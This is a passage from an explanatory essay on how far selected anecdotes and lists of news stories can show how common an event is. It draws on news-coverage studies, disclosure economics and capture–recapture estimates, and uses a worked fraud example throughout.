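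Rarity alone was not enough, however. Eight of the 12 unconfirmed suspicions concerned rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, and each rested on one patient. A rare disorder can strike by coincidence just after someone starts a new drug. Suppose it strikes five people in a million each year, and ten million people are taking some new drug. About 50 of them will develop the disorder that year by coincidence, and a doctor may write to a journal about any of them. The five tetracycline patients were more convincing because the same coincidence would have had to happen repeatedly with one drug.

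The other four unconfirmed suspicions concerned common problems, such as hair loss in women on the contraceptive pill. More anecdotes about hair loss followed, but Venning gave them no weight because many women lose hair without taking the pill. A lack of confirmation doesn't prove a suspicion false. Some of the reactions may be real but so rare that nobody has reported a second case, and confirming others would have required large studies that nobody carried out.

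These figures apply to reports that doctors thought worth sending to a leading journal and that editors agreed to print. Stories that people tell each other haven't been filtered this way, so they are probably less reliable. A follow-up article, *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III* (Venning, 1983), started from 18 side effects known to be important and found that the first alert had almost always been an anecdote. That is a good reason to read anecdotes, but it doesn't show how many are true, because the list included only side effects that had been confirmed.

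One of the seven doubtful reports that proved correct linked the contraceptive pill to heart attacks. Heart attacks are common enough that no single case could have established the link. Confirmation took seven years, and general acceptance took 13.

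## Why a list of news stories says little about a rate

Venning's 47 drug reports got into print because a doctor thought each suspicion worth writing up and an editor agreed. A fraud victim has to get past more people than that to end up on a stranger's list of links. Somebody has to notice the fraud, a news outlet has to find it worth a story, and the stranger has to come across the story and decide to keep it:

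items on the list = cases × share noticed × share covered × share found × share kept

Each share is a proportion of what got through the previous step. The product of the first two is the coverage rate, the share of real cases that get into the news. A reader of the list sees only the number on the left and would need all four shares to work out the number of cases.

### What gets through

The first step favours large losses and victims who are willing to talk. Someone who loses a small sum may assume it was a mistake. A case that goes to the police or to court also leaves a record that a reporter can find.

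Outlets favour events that are sudden, dramatic and close to their audience. Researchers can check this with natural disasters, because officials record them whether or not they make the news. The University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026) describes a comparison of over 2,600 recorded disasters with a database of 20,000 news sources. Foreign outlets were more likely to report a disaster if it was sudden, made for striking pictures, killed more people, or happened in a country with close personal ties to their own, measured partly by Facebook friendships. The researchers estimate that German media would treat a storm that killed 62 people in Mexico much like one that killed 100 in Bangladesh. According to the University of Warwick, an earthquake raises the volume of news articles by 7.4%, while floods and droughts produce no systematic rise.

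An older study of American television news, by Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg, found an even larger difference. Our World in Data's *How many deaths make a natural disaster newsworthy?* (2017) reports that a food shortage had to kill nearly 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcano that killed one person.

News outlets would be selective even without the competition for clicks that O'Callahan blamed. In *What is Newsworthy?*, Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) model an outlet whose only aim is to serve its audience. Every story takes space from another, so the outlet reports an event only if people who didn't hear about it would make a serious enough mistake. In practice, this means reporting whatever departs most from what people already expect. Armona and colleagues tested the model on American evening news from 1968 to 2013, and it explained many of the patterns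 in when broadcasters covered the stock market, unemployment, the weather and military casualties. It also accounted for much of what had looked like a preference for bad news about jobs.

Searching for news stories to compile a list favours cases that many outlets covered. *Newspaper reporting of homicide-suicide and mental illness* looked for articles about 60 killings in England and Wales in which the killer also died by suicide. It found an average of about 22 relevant articles per incident, but some incidents had none and one had 115. Someone searching online will probably find the case with 115 articles first, and may count it more than once.

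Finally, the compiler keeps only the stories that fit his point, leaving out the one in which the bank stopped the payment in time and the one in which the police decided the customer had made it all up.

### A list of 40 in either country

Suppose the news covers one fraud case in 100, which produces 10,000 stories if the fraud is common and 100 if it is rare. The stranger wants a list of 40 and is willing to search until he has it. He needs to find 0.4% of the available stories if the fraud is common and 40% if it is rare, which takes longer but gives the same list. Since he will almost certainly succeed either way, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as it was for the five links. If the woman mistook the 40 victims for 40 adults picked at random, she would multiply her odds that the fraud is common by 100 forty times, a factor of 1 followed by 80 zeros.

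Adding more true stories to the list hardly helps at first. Suppose the stranger can find everything in print, and the number of stories in the rare country varies by luck around 100. He could fill a list of 80 about 98% of the time, so doubling the list to that length raises the ratio only from 1 to 1.02. He could fill a list of 100 about half the time, for a ratio of about 2. Further items count for much more because the rare country often won't have enough stories to fill a longer list. A later section covers such lists.

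How soon the supply runs out depends on the coverage rate, which varies widely. A study cited in the literature review *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* found that about 1% of Australian suicides reached the media. In India, *Coverage of suicide deaths in newspapers and perceptions of suicide loss survivors* put the figure at 39%, based on interviews about 155 deaths. Newspapers covered 54 of the 60 English and Welsh homicide-suicides, or 90%. In *Images of protest*, McCarthy, McPhail and Smith compared police records of demonstrations in Washington with coverage in two newspapers and on three television networks, and found that the media cover only a small fraction of protests.

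The verdict on the 40 links also depends on a guess about how much fraud the news covers. If the news covered only one fraud in 1,000, the country where fraud is rare would have about ten stories, and nobody could honestly list 40. A reader who dismisses the list should have some reason to think that even that country would have enough stories to fill it.

The coverage rate may also depend on which hypothesis is true. If outlets report what people don't expect, they will cover a larger share of cases in the rare country than in the common one, which has about 2,700 new victims every day. Suppose they cover one case in 100 in the rare country and one in 10,000 in the common one. Both countries then produce 100 stories a year, so even someone who collects and correctly counts every story learns nothing about the rate.

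### Cardiologists, robbers and police officers

In his 2015 Slate Star Codex essay *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander showed how easily anyone can make such a list. He begins by remarking that becoming a cardiologist takes a special sort of person, then lists news stories about cardiologists. One in Maryland performed over 500 dangerous and unnecessary operations to make money, and others in California, Philadelphia, North Carolina and Kentucky did similar things. His list also has harassers, a child molester, a man who hired a hitman to kill a rival cardiologist, and another fighting extradition to Uganda on charges that include seven murders.

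Alexander then admits that, as far as he knows, cardiologists are as ethical as anyone else. He had picked on them because one had recently yelled at him for calling late at night about a patient with a heart emergency.

The list is long partly because its criteria are loose. It covers offences from insurance fraud to murder, in more than one country, and includes a cardiologist who was falsely accused. Restricting it to one crime in one country in one year would leave far fewer stories to choose from. The method works for large groups and familiar kinds of wrongdoing, so Alexander goes a little too far in concluding that a motivated writer could do this to any group. Lighthouse keepers, for example, are so few that nobody could find 40 murders by them last year, and it would be reasonable to worry about them if somebody did.

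The second half of the title comes from some arithmetic. There are over a billion Chinese people, so if one in 1,000 is a robber, there are a million Chinese robbers. Describing one every ten seconds for twelve hours a day would take nearly eight months. (Alexander says four, which is how long it would take without breaks.) Someone who listened to the whole list would still have no reason to think that Chinese people are unusually likely to rob anyone. Most people have learned not to generalise from one example, but it is less obvious that a million examples can be just as useless.

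Alexander borrowed the phrase "Chinese robber fallacy" from Alyssa Vance, who used it for a different mistake. In Vance's version, someone attributes a general problem to one group and leaves out the rate in other groups, which have it "just as much (or even more so)". In Alexander's version, the person gives no rate at all.

A person can make one mistake without the other. Suppose all 40 of the stranger's victims are customers of one bank. If the fraud hits 1% of every bank's customers, he is right that it is common at this bank, but blaming the bank would be Vance's fallacy. If the fraud is rare everywhere but five times as frequent at this bank, he is right to single the bank out but wrong to suggest that many of its customers have lost money.

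Counting news stories about both groups is a poor way to supply the missing comparison, because outlets may cover the groups differently. Bagley, Burtner and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying racial disparities in media representations of gun violence at scale*, matched 35,991 American news articles to the shootings they described. A mass shooting in a mostly white neighbourhood would get about ten articles on average, while one with the same characteristics in a neighbourhood where most residents were people of colour would get about four. Shootings that involved the police got more coverage in the second kind of neighbourhood. Counting articles would therefore overstate the number of mass shootings in mostly white neighbourhoods, relative to the others, by a factor of about 2.5, and understate the relative number of shootings there that involved the police.

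Alexander also discusses police brutality, a subject many of his readers would already have had opinions about. He says that the United States has about 100,000 police officers and starts a rough calculation by assuming one horrible story a week and fifty cases that never make the news for each one that does. He stops there, but the total would be about 2,650 cases a year, or 2.7 for every 100 officers. He then says that the 100,000 was a lie. With 500,000 officers the rate would be 0.5 per 100, and with ten million it would be 0.03. He refuses to give the real number and tells readers to look it up.

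This doesn't show that brutality is rare. The fifty unreported cases are also a guess, and doubling them would nearly double the rate. But someone who doesn't know the number of officers to within a factor of ten cannot have based her opinion on a rate.

### Littlewood's law and the news

The essayist Gwern extends the argument about large numbers in *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*. The mathematician J. E. Littlewood considered an event surprising if its odds were one in a million. If a person experiences one event per second for eight waking hours a day, she experiences a million events in about 35 days. She should therefore expect one such "miracle" about once a month, which is Littlewood's law.

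If a coincidence has a one-in-a-million chance of happening to any given person on a given day, it will happen about 250 times a day in a country of 250 million people, or over 90,000 times a year. The world has about eight billion people, and phones and social media can carry a story from almost any of them to everyone else. A newspaper has room for perhaps a few hundred stories a day. Gwern concludes that the news could consist entirely of accurately reported extreme flukes.

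Gwern contrasts a village of 100 people with a "global village" of ten billion. Ten stories of bad behaviour in the small village might involve a tenth of its inhabitants, so they are some evidence of what the neighbours are like. Ten stories from the global village are much weaker evidence, because they involve a billionth of the population and somebody chose them for being strange.

Flukes can also have causes that nobody would guess. In early 2017, many people took dozens of threats against Jewish institutions in the United States as a sign that Donald Trump's election had emboldened anti-Semites. Some of the threats turned out to come from a left-wing journalist, and the rest apparently came from one other person, a Jewish man in Israel who may have had a brain tumour that altered his personality.

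Gwern shows that the news *could* consist of flukes, but not that it does. Newspapers also report budgets and football results, and the British ones covered nearly every homicide-suicide, typical or not. People can also learn something from a fluke. When a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed his airliner in 2015, he kept the captain out with a cockpit door built to stop hijackers. The crash was extraordinary, but it exposed a weakness in a door that many other aircraft had. It provided almost no evidence about how many pilots would do such a thing. Gwern's argument applies better the more a claim concerns a rate.

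### Causes of death and causes of headlines

Deaths are useful for comparing news coverage with how often things happen, because officials record almost all deaths along with their causes. The most recent large comparison is Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025). It covers the 12 leading causes of death in the United States in 2023, plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism, which get a lot of attention. These 15 causes accounted for 76% of American deaths that year. The researchers searched a database for articles about each cause in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website.

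Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of the deaths but got 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together got more than half. In the New York Times, homicide's share of articles was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times. The three outlets have very different politics, but their coverage was much closer to one another's than to the death statistics, so a reader can't remove the skew by reading one from each political side.

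To avoid counting passing mentions, the researchers included an article only if it mentioned a cause several times, according to the paper on their methods, *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Acisu, 2025). This rule often cut the number of articles by half or more, mainly by excluding obituaries and similar articles. Repeating the search on more than 200 American news sources gave similar shares, with somewhat more coverage of cancer and slightly less of terrorism.

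The terrorism figure is still very rough. The United States had 16 terrorism deaths in 2023, but the search also caught articles about terrorism in foreign conflicts, in a year that included the Hamas attack on Israel. The search terms for homicide included "shooting", "assault" and "killing", so they must have matched articles about crimes in which nobody died, and probably some about wars. In an earlier version of the comparison, a student named Owen Shen found homicide over-represented by a factor of 31 and terrorism by a factor of 3,900 (Nieman Lab, 2019). The two versions have fairly similar figures for homicide, and their terrorism figures differ by a factor of almost five, but both show a huge distortion.

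Calvin Isch's *Death in the news* instead counted articles per death for 14 risks from 1999 to 2020. Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* puts the number of articles in the study at 823,406. Isch found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. Someone who judged by articles alone would therefore overrate homicide about a hundredfold relative to heart disease, which is also the size of the gap between the two fraud hypotheses.

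Causes that kill more people don't reliably get more media attention. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (Pilar, Eyler and colleagues, 2020) ranked underlying causes such as tobacco, poor diet and firearms by deaths and by media mentions, and found almost no correlation between the two rankings (−0.02). Coverage also tracks changes over time poorly. In Isch's data, changes in the number of deaths explained only about 2% of the changes in coverage.

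It is less clear how much news coverage misleads readers about how common an event is. The Technical University of Munich's *Risk perception influenced less by media than previously thought* describes a study in which people did not overestimate how often dramatic deaths happen, and deaths among people they knew affected their sense of risk more than the news did.

Gwern suggests, perhaps not entirely seriously, that newspapers should make coverage proportional, so that a year with 50 fewer murders would get 50 headlines about the murders that didn't happen. Armona and colleagues reject proportional coverage even for an ideal outlet, since nobody in Los Angeles wants as much coverage of a sunny day as of a snowy one. Our World in Data doesn't ask for an exact match either, and concedes that a paper full of stories about kidney failure would soon go out of business. Both are surely right about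 what makes a good newspaper, but the better a paper is at reporting surprising events, the less its stories can serve as a sample of all events.

### When the reporter says the case is typical

Journalists could object that they look for a person whose story represents a wider problem rather than choosing victims at random, so one good case should count for as much as all the others the reporter came across. Some scholars consider it a duty to choose a representative case. Craig (2003), in *The Promise and Peril of Anecdotes in News Coverage*, quotes Dolf Zillmann and Hans-Bernd Brosius, who call it inappropriate to illustrate a group of events with an uncharacteristic one.

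For *Journalistic Use of Exemplars to Humanize Health News*, Hinnant, Len-Rios and Young interviewed 42 health journalists and editors and surveyed many more. The journalists rated cases below experts and statistics as an aid to understanding. They chose cases to inform people, but also to connect with them and get their attention. A typical victim, such as someone who lost £300 and got it back, may inform people well but is unlikely to lead the evening news, because the case may not connect with them or get their attention.

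Much reporting doesn't mention a wider problem. In *Examining disparities in harmful reporting on community firearm violence*, Beard, Eschliman and colleagues (2026) analysed a random sample of local television reports about shootings in Philadelphia in 2021. About 94% of the coverage focused on particular shootings rather than on trends, causes or solutions. In earlier work, they found that the city's stations over-reported shootings of children, mass shootings and shootings in richer neighbourhoods. Local bulletins are short, and a long investigation would probably cover more of the wider problem and give a more representative picture of the shootings.

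Even a conscientious reporter may not know what is typical. Suppose she has had letters from 50 fraud victims, picks the most representative one and writes truthfully that he is one of many. Even if the fraud rate is only 0.01%, the country has 10,000 victims, who could easily have sent those 50 letters. Her choice helps readers understand what the fraud is like, including how the caller talks and how the bank responds, but it hardly helps them tell whether the rate is 1% or 0.01%.

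To show how common something is, a news story has to include more than the case itself. The obvious addition is a rate from a source that would also have recorded a low one, such as a survey or a bank's complete records. The rate is then the evidence, and the victim's case illustrates it. *Exemplars Can Affect Readers' Judgment About News Story* (Kinnally, Burkett and colleagues, 2014) found that a simple chart of the overall figures reduced some of the misunderstanding caused by the example in an article about hunger. But reporters have a reason to leave such figures out. In his Mother Jones column, Kevin Drum repeats an old newsroom saying that every number in a story loses 10% of the readers.

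If a story makes a claim about one group, it should also give the same figure for a comparison group. Alexander, writing about claims of a "war on police" (discussed in a later section), suggests asking whether the rate has risen or fallen, whether it is higher than for other people, and whether it still seems frightening once calculated. Readers can't answer any of these questions if they are told only that forty customers of a bank lost money. They could answer the second if they were told that the bank's customers are five times as likely as others to lose money, but the risk could still be tiny.

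Documents can also be evidence about a rate if they show a practice and not just an incident. A customer whose bank refused a refund is one case. If the reporter also has the bank's written instruction to refuse every such claim, the story covers everyone who claimed while the instruction was in force. Records of the fraud itself can be stronger still. Suppose the police raid a call centre and a newspaper reports that the centre's accounts list payments from 60,000 different victims last year. If the accounts are genuine, the rare hypothesis is false, because it allows only 10,000 victims in the whole country.

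## When a selected list is strong evidence

Like the call centre's accounts, a list of news stories can refute the hypothesis that fraud is rare if it is longer than a country with rare fraud could plausibly produce. If the news covers one fraud case in 1,000, the country where fraud is common has about 1,000 stories a year and the country where it is rare has about ten. The chance that the second country reaches 40 stories in a year by luck is less than one in a trillion.

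A short list can be equally strong evidence that an event is rare, but only if the compiler tried to find more stories. A stranger who stops at 40 because 40 is enough has shown only that there are at least 40. If he searches every newspaper for the whole year and finds 12, that is the full count. Twelve is about what we would expect if the event were rare, and far too few if it were common.

If the woman were certain of the coverage rate, those 12 stories would favour the rare hypothesis by a factor with over 400 digits, but she shouldn't be certain of it. Suppose she is 90% sure that the news covers one case in 1,000, but thinks there is a 10% chance that reporters are neglecting this fraud and cover only one in 100,000. A common fraud that reporters neglected would also produce about ten stories. The 12 stories then favour the rare hypothesis by only 9 to 1, which lowers her probability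 for the common one from 20% to about 3%.

The list of 40 becomes weaker evidence in the same way. If she gives a 10% chance to the news covering one case in 100, there might be 100 stories even if cases are rare, enough for the stranger to fill his list. The ratio in favour of the common hypothesis falls to about 10, and her probability for that hypothesis rises to 71%. Either list is still good evidence, but its strength is limited by how well she knows the coverage rate.

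She also needs to know that the search was thorough. She can easily check this by recalling a few fraud stories she has come across elsewhere and seeing whether they are on the list. If she recalls five and the list has only one of them, the stranger has probably missed most of the published stories.

The cases on a selected list can also be weaker than we would expect if the claim were true. Someone who argues that the fraud ruins people will naturally pick his worst case, so if that case is a man who lost £80 and got it back within a week, the fraud probably doesn't ruin many people. Suppose the average loss is either £3,000 or £5,000, and individual losses follow a bell curve around the average with a standard deviation of £1,000. A victim picked at random is 7.4 times as likely to have lost £5,000 if the average is £5,000 as if it is £3,000.

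Now suppose the stranger looked at ten victims and reports the largest loss, which is again £5,000. The other nine must all have lost less. If the average is £5,000, the chance of that is 1 in 512, the same as nine coin flips all landing tails. If the average is £3,000, the chance is 81%. Multiplying 7.4 by (1/512)/0.81 gives about 1/56, so the same £5,000 loss is now strong evidence for the *lower* average. This works only if the case is the worst he could find. A campaigner may instead prefer a victim whom readers will like, or one willing to be photographed.

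### "I would have heard about it by now"

Sandy Goldberg, a philosopher at Northwestern University, describes in the Illinois Times how people treat an absence of news as evidence that something hasn't happened. Anyone who hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can safely assume that it is still standing. But a friend of Goldberg's wrongly denied that extreme poverty had fallen greatly around the world in the past two decades, because he was sure he would have heard about it. The fall had received relatively little news coverage.

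Goldberg analysed this kind of inference in a 2010 book and in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists the book's five conditions for trusting such an inference. A source must cover the subject, and it must be reliable at finding out and reporting such things. Enough time must have passed for a report to appear. The source must have been silent, and the listener must be someone a report would have reached.

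These conditions fit easily into a likelihood ratio. Let d be the probability that she would have heard by now if the claim were true. Hearing nothing then has a probability of 1 − d if the claim is true and close to 1 if it is false, so it counts against the claim by a factor of

1 / (1 − d)

The factor is 100 if d is 99%, but only 2 if d is 50%. Small doubts add up quickly. Suppose she has heard nothing and is 90% sure of each of the other four conditions, given that the earlier ones hold. Then d is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and the factor is about 3.

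People probably tend to set d too high. Goldberg points out that many readers still expect the local coverage they used to get, although there are now far fewer local outlets. He also describes a devoted Fox News viewer who dismisses reliable reports on climate change because he hasn't seen them on Fox.

In the fraud example, d depends on what the woman hasn't heard. She shouldn't expect to have read about any particular victim. But if a million people lost money in one year, banks would see it in their accounts, a crime survey would probably pick it up, and a total that large would make headlines. If she has heard of no such total two years later, that is fair evidence against the common hypothesis, though it would have been almost no evidence two months after the fraud appeared.

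### When the source has something to hide

A newspaper usually leaves a story out for lack of space or interest, but a company may leave out a figure because it looks bad. Economists have studied what an audience should conclude when a source can hide facts but can't invent them.

Suppose five banks have fraud rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 victims per 1,000 customers. Each bank knows its own rate, customers know this, and auditors would catch any lie. At first, customers assume that a bank that publishes nothing has the average rate of 3, so the banks with rates of 1 and 2 gain by publishing. Customers then raise their estimate for a silent bank to 4, the average of the remaining rates, so the bank with a rate of 3 gains by publishing too. The estimate rises to 4.5, the bank with a rate of 4 publishes, and customers can infer that the last silent bank has a rate of 5.

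The customers end up knowing all five rates, although no law required anyone to publish them. This result goes back to Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*. In Milgrom's version, buyers assume that any product information a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

The process stops early if a silent bank might have nothing to publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, wanted to explain why managers withhold forecasts that would move their company's share price without affecting its earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether the manager has a forecast at all. Suppose each bank has a 50% chance of never having counted its victims, and customers think all five rates equally likely. A bank that has counted and found a rate of 4 or 5 can hide among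 those that haven't counted. Of the silent banks, five in seven don't know their rate, which averages 3, and two in seven are hiding an average of 4.5. Customers therefore expect a silent bank to have a rate of about 3.4. A bank with a rate of 3 still publishes, but one with a rate of 4 does better by staying silent.

The stranger's silence is ambiguous in the same way unless the woman knows how hard he searched, because he may not have found the stories he didn't post.

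A source with a lot of data can mislead by withholding only part of it. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) models a sender who can drop any observations but can't alter the rest. The sender's best strategy is to drop just enough to make the remainder look like a complete and honest data set from a better situation. Gao's example is the seller of a prediction program, which could, for instance, forecast rain. The first two columns of the table give the results that a good and a bad program produce. The last two show how a seller with 150 forecasts from a bad program can make it look like a good one.

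| Result | Good program | Bad program | 150 forecasts from the bad program | After dropping 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast dry, stayed dry | 60% | 40% | 60 | 60 |
| Forecast rain, it rained | 20% | 20% | 30 | 20 |
| Forecast rain, stayed dry | 10% | 30% | 45 | 10 |
| Forecast dry, it rained | 10% | 10% | 15 | 10 |

The last column matches the good program exactly, so nobody could detect the trick by studying those 100 forecasts. Gao concludes that readers need some idea of how much data the sender should have. If they know that the seller ran 150 forecasts, they can detect the trick because the file contains only 100. If they know only that nobody could have run more than 150, then a seller who submits over 100 must have a good program.

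This puts honest sellers with little data at a disadvantage. In one version of the example, a reader initially thinks the program is equally likely to be good or bad. A small data set that fits the good program perfectly lowers her probability that it is good to 31%, because so many sellers of bad programs could have produced it.

The seller of the bad program needs 1.5 times as much data because that is the largest ratio between the first two columns (60% to 40%). By the same calculation, a campaigner surveying the country where fraud is rare has to interview about 100,000 people to show 1,000 interviews with ten victims, and throw away 99,000 interviews with people who weren't defrauded. A bank that wants fraud to look rare in the country where it is common needs only about 1,010 interviews, from which it drops the ten victims. So if interviews can only be dropped, faking a high rate takes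 far more of them than hiding one. A campaigner who uses a news list doesn't need the extra interviews, because nobody expects the list to include people who weren't defrauded.

### When the worst of ten tells more than one at random

Selection can even help a reader who knows about it. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest values from a larger pool with the same number of values picked at random. For some distributions, the highest values are more informative.

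The victims' average loss is again either £3,000 or £5,000. The woman will see one loss and wants no more than a 5% chance of choosing the higher average when the lower one is true. If the victim is random, she should choose the higher average only for a loss above £4,645, and she will miss it 36% of the time when it is true. If she knows the loss is the largest of ten, she should raise the cutoff to £5,568, and she will miss the higher average only 3.5% of the time when it is true.

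The largest of ten losses is a better guide to the average than a single random loss because it varies less. Its standard deviation is about £590, against £1,000 for the random loss. It is typically about £1,540 above the average, but she can allow for that. Seeing all ten losses would be better still.

All this relies on the bell curve, which has a thin upper tail, so the largest of ten values is seldom extremely large. Let F(ε) be the probability that the random part of a loss is ε or less. Choosing from a larger pool always helps the reader if −log F(ε) is log-concave, which means that its logarithm never curves upwards, and always hurts her if that logarithm never curves downwards. (When the source reports several values, the corresponding condition for a benefit is that f/F is log-concave, where f is the density of the random part.)

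The exponential distribution has a thicker upper tail and fails the test. If losses had that shape, with the same standard deviation and the same £2,000 gap between the two hypotheses, the largest of ten would have a standard deviation of about £1,240. The woman would then miss the higher average 68% of the time, compared with 63% for a random loss. The Gumbel distribution lies between the two cases. Choosing the largest value from it adds a fixed amount, which she can subtract, so the largest loss is exactly as informative as a random one. Real fraud losses probably include a few enormous ones, so the worst case in the news is likely to reflect luck more than the average.

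How the source selects also matters. In a 2018 draft, Di Tillio and colleagues found that when values follow a bell curve, those reported because they pass a fixed threshold are less informative than random ones, even if the reader knows the threshold. The largest few values from a pool of known size are more informative than random ones. An editor who runs every fraud story involving more than a certain sum is applying a threshold.

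Finally, the woman has to know that somebody selected the loss. If she mistakes the largest of ten losses for a random one and keeps the £4,645 cutoff, she will wrongly choose the higher average 40% of the time instead of 5%. According to the draft, however, someone who strongly doubts a claim initially can make better decisions with the larger of two values than with a random one, even if she doesn't know it was selected. She demands so much evidence that selection rarely leads her to accept a false claim, and it makes her more likely to accept a true one.

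### Registers built from news stories

A register avoids some of these problems because its compilers try to include every case of a defined kind and say how they searched. News stories can be a good source for a register. In 2015 and 2016 the Guardian searched the web for reports of people killed by the police in the United States and published the results as a database called The Counted. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared the 2015 entries with official statistics based on death certificates.

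They began by making the definitions match. The Counted had 1,146 deaths, and they removed 60 that the official category wouldn't cover, such as killings by officers in domestic disputes and most deaths in which a police car accidentally hit someone. Then they looked up the remaining 1,086 people in the national death records. (They couldn't match 95 of them, and assumed that the official statistics had classified those deaths correctly as often as the rest.)

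| | Official statistics count it as a police killing | Official statistics do not |
|---|---|---|
| In The Counted | 487 | 599 |
| Not in The Counted | 36 | about 44 (estimated) |

The news-based register had more than twice as many police killings as the official statistics. The government knew about the other deaths but had filed most of them as ordinary assaults, usually because the coroner or medical examiner hadn't mentioned the police on the death certificate. It misfiled 53% of the deaths from gunshots and 86% of the rest, most of which involved Tasers. Among states with at least ten matched deaths, the misfiling rate was 18% in Washington and 100% in Oklahoma, so a ranking of states by the official figures would be close to meaningless.

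A later study, *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* (2021), estimated that the official statistics missed 55.5% of such deaths from 1980 to 2018, or about 17,100 out of 30,800. It treated The Counted as complete, which makes the estimate slightly low. The news-based registers it used covered only 2005 to 2019, so the figures for earlier decades rest on the assumption that the errors followed a similar pattern.

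### Counting what both lists missed

The 44 deaths in the bottom corner of the table are on neither list. Feldman and colleagues estimated them by a method called capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between two lists. The official statistics contain 487 + 36 = 523 police killings, and The Counted had found 487 of these, or 93.1%. If it was equally good at finding the killings that the official statistics missed, its 1,086 deaths are 93.1% of the true total:

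total = (deaths on list A × deaths on list B) / deaths on both = (1,086 × 523) / 487 ≈ 1,166

The two lists together have 1,122 deaths, which leaves 44. By the same reasoning, the official statistics had found 44.9% of the total.

The formula assumes that a death on one list is no more likely than any other death to be on the second list. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) estimates deaths in armed conflicts, and its *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* warns that this assumption is usually false for these deaths. A killing on one list is generally more likely than average to be on the others. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) explains that lists of killings favour well-known victims and killings that happen in cities, in daylight and in front of witnesses willing to talk. Families may be afraid to report other killings,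 especially if the killers worked for the state.

Suppose, in an extreme case, that 5,000 of the 10,000 victims in the rare country complain to everyone and the other 5,000 tell nobody. Each victim who complains has an 80% chance of being in the police file and an independent 80% chance of being in a newspaper's register. Each list then has 4,000 victims and they share 3,200, so the formula gives 4,000 × 4,000 / 3,200 = 5,000. This estimate leaves out all the victims who tell nobody, and no one could detect the mistake from the two lists alone. HRDAG generally uses three or more lists, which allow some checks on how the lists depend on one another.

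Feldman and colleagues had only two lists, and both depended partly on what the police chose to release, so they repeated the calculation with the strongest dependence that Lum and Ball had reported, from lists of homicides in Syria. This raised the estimated number of deaths missing from both lists from 44 to about 111, and the total to 1,233. The Counted would still have found 88% of the deaths, because it missed so few of the official cases. It was most likely to miss rural deaths, since rural areas have less local news and some of it isn't online.

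Feldman and colleagues noted in a correction to their paper that Lum and Ball had estimated an average of 1,250 deaths a year from two other government data sets, after allowing for dependence. That figure is reassuringly similar.

News searches worked well here because American news outlets report nearly every killing by the police, but they cover protests much less completely. In the comparison with police records in Washington mentioned earlier, the media had covered only a small fraction of the demonstrations, so a register of protests built from the same outlets would mostly reflect which ones editors chose to cover. In a war, human rights groups may miss the same killings that reporters miss. A register compiled from news stories can't be more complete than the news, and the only way to find out how complete the news is for a given kind of event is to compare it with another source.

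Even a very incomplete register can help with the fraud question, because the two hypotheses differ so much in the number of victims. Suppose the police file has 8,000 victims, and a newspaper has a register of 100 victims whom its reporters found without help from the police. The police file should contain about 80 of the 100 if the fraud is rare, but only about one if it is common. Finding only one would be strong evidence that the fraud is common. Finding 80 would be weaker evidence that it is rare, because the reporters may have found more of their victims through the police or the courts than they admit, and the overlap would then be large even if the fraud is common.

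### Two cheap tests

Most people don't have time to build a register, but they can repeat somebody's search for a comparison group. If the stranger has 40 stories about customers of one bank, the woman can search the same newspapers over the same period for stories about a second bank, with the same search terms. If the coverage rate and the thoroughness of the search are the same for both banks, they cancel out:

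stories about bank A / stories about bank B = (fraud rate at A × customers of A) / (fraud rate at B × customers of B)

Suppose bank A has three times as many customers. If she finds 13 stories about bank B, the two rates are about the same, and the 40 stories are no reason to avoid bank A. If she finds only two, bank A's customers seem to face nearly seven times the risk, though by chance she could easily have found four. The test fails if outlets find one group's stories more newsworthy, as American newspapers do with mass shootings in white neighbourhoods.

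To estimate how common the fraud is, she can compare it with a crime whose total she knows. Suppose a survey found 100,000 cases of an older card fraud last year, and the same search finds 100 stories about it, a coverage rate of one story per 1,000 cases. At that rate, 12 stories about the new fraud suggest about 12,000 cases. Newspapers probably prefer to report a new fraud, so the true number may be lower. It could be as high as a million only if they covered the new fraud far less than the old one. This is the easiest way to estimate the coverage rate, and not knowing that rate limited what she could learn from both the 12 stories and the 40.

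The other test is to compile the opposite list with equal effort. Suppose the stranger claims that banks refuse to refund victims, and he has 20 stories of refusals that took him an hour to find. The woman spends an hour looking for victims who got their money back and finds five. If she takes the two lists at face value, banks refuse 80% of the time. If she thinks a refusal is three times as likely as a refund to make the news, her estimate falls to 57%. If she had found 60 refunds instead, his list would have been no evidence that refusals are the norm.

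People can easily cheat at this without meaning to, so it helps to fix the search terms and the time limit beforehand, or to have someone who disagrees do the search. The test corrects for bias in the search but not for bias in what newspapers choose to report, which is why she still had to guess at the factor of three. It also works only when the opposite kind of event makes the news. It can't test the claim that the fraud is common, because newspapers don't run stories about people who answered the phone and lost nothing.

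## Judging whether something is increasing

A news list can't show how common something is unless the reader knows the coverage rate. Trends look easier. If the news covers the same share of cases every year, the coverage rate cancels out, and twice as many stories means twice as many cases. But the share can change too:

stories in year 2 / stories in year 1 = (cases in year 2 / cases in year 1) × (coverage rate in year 2 / coverage rate in year 1)

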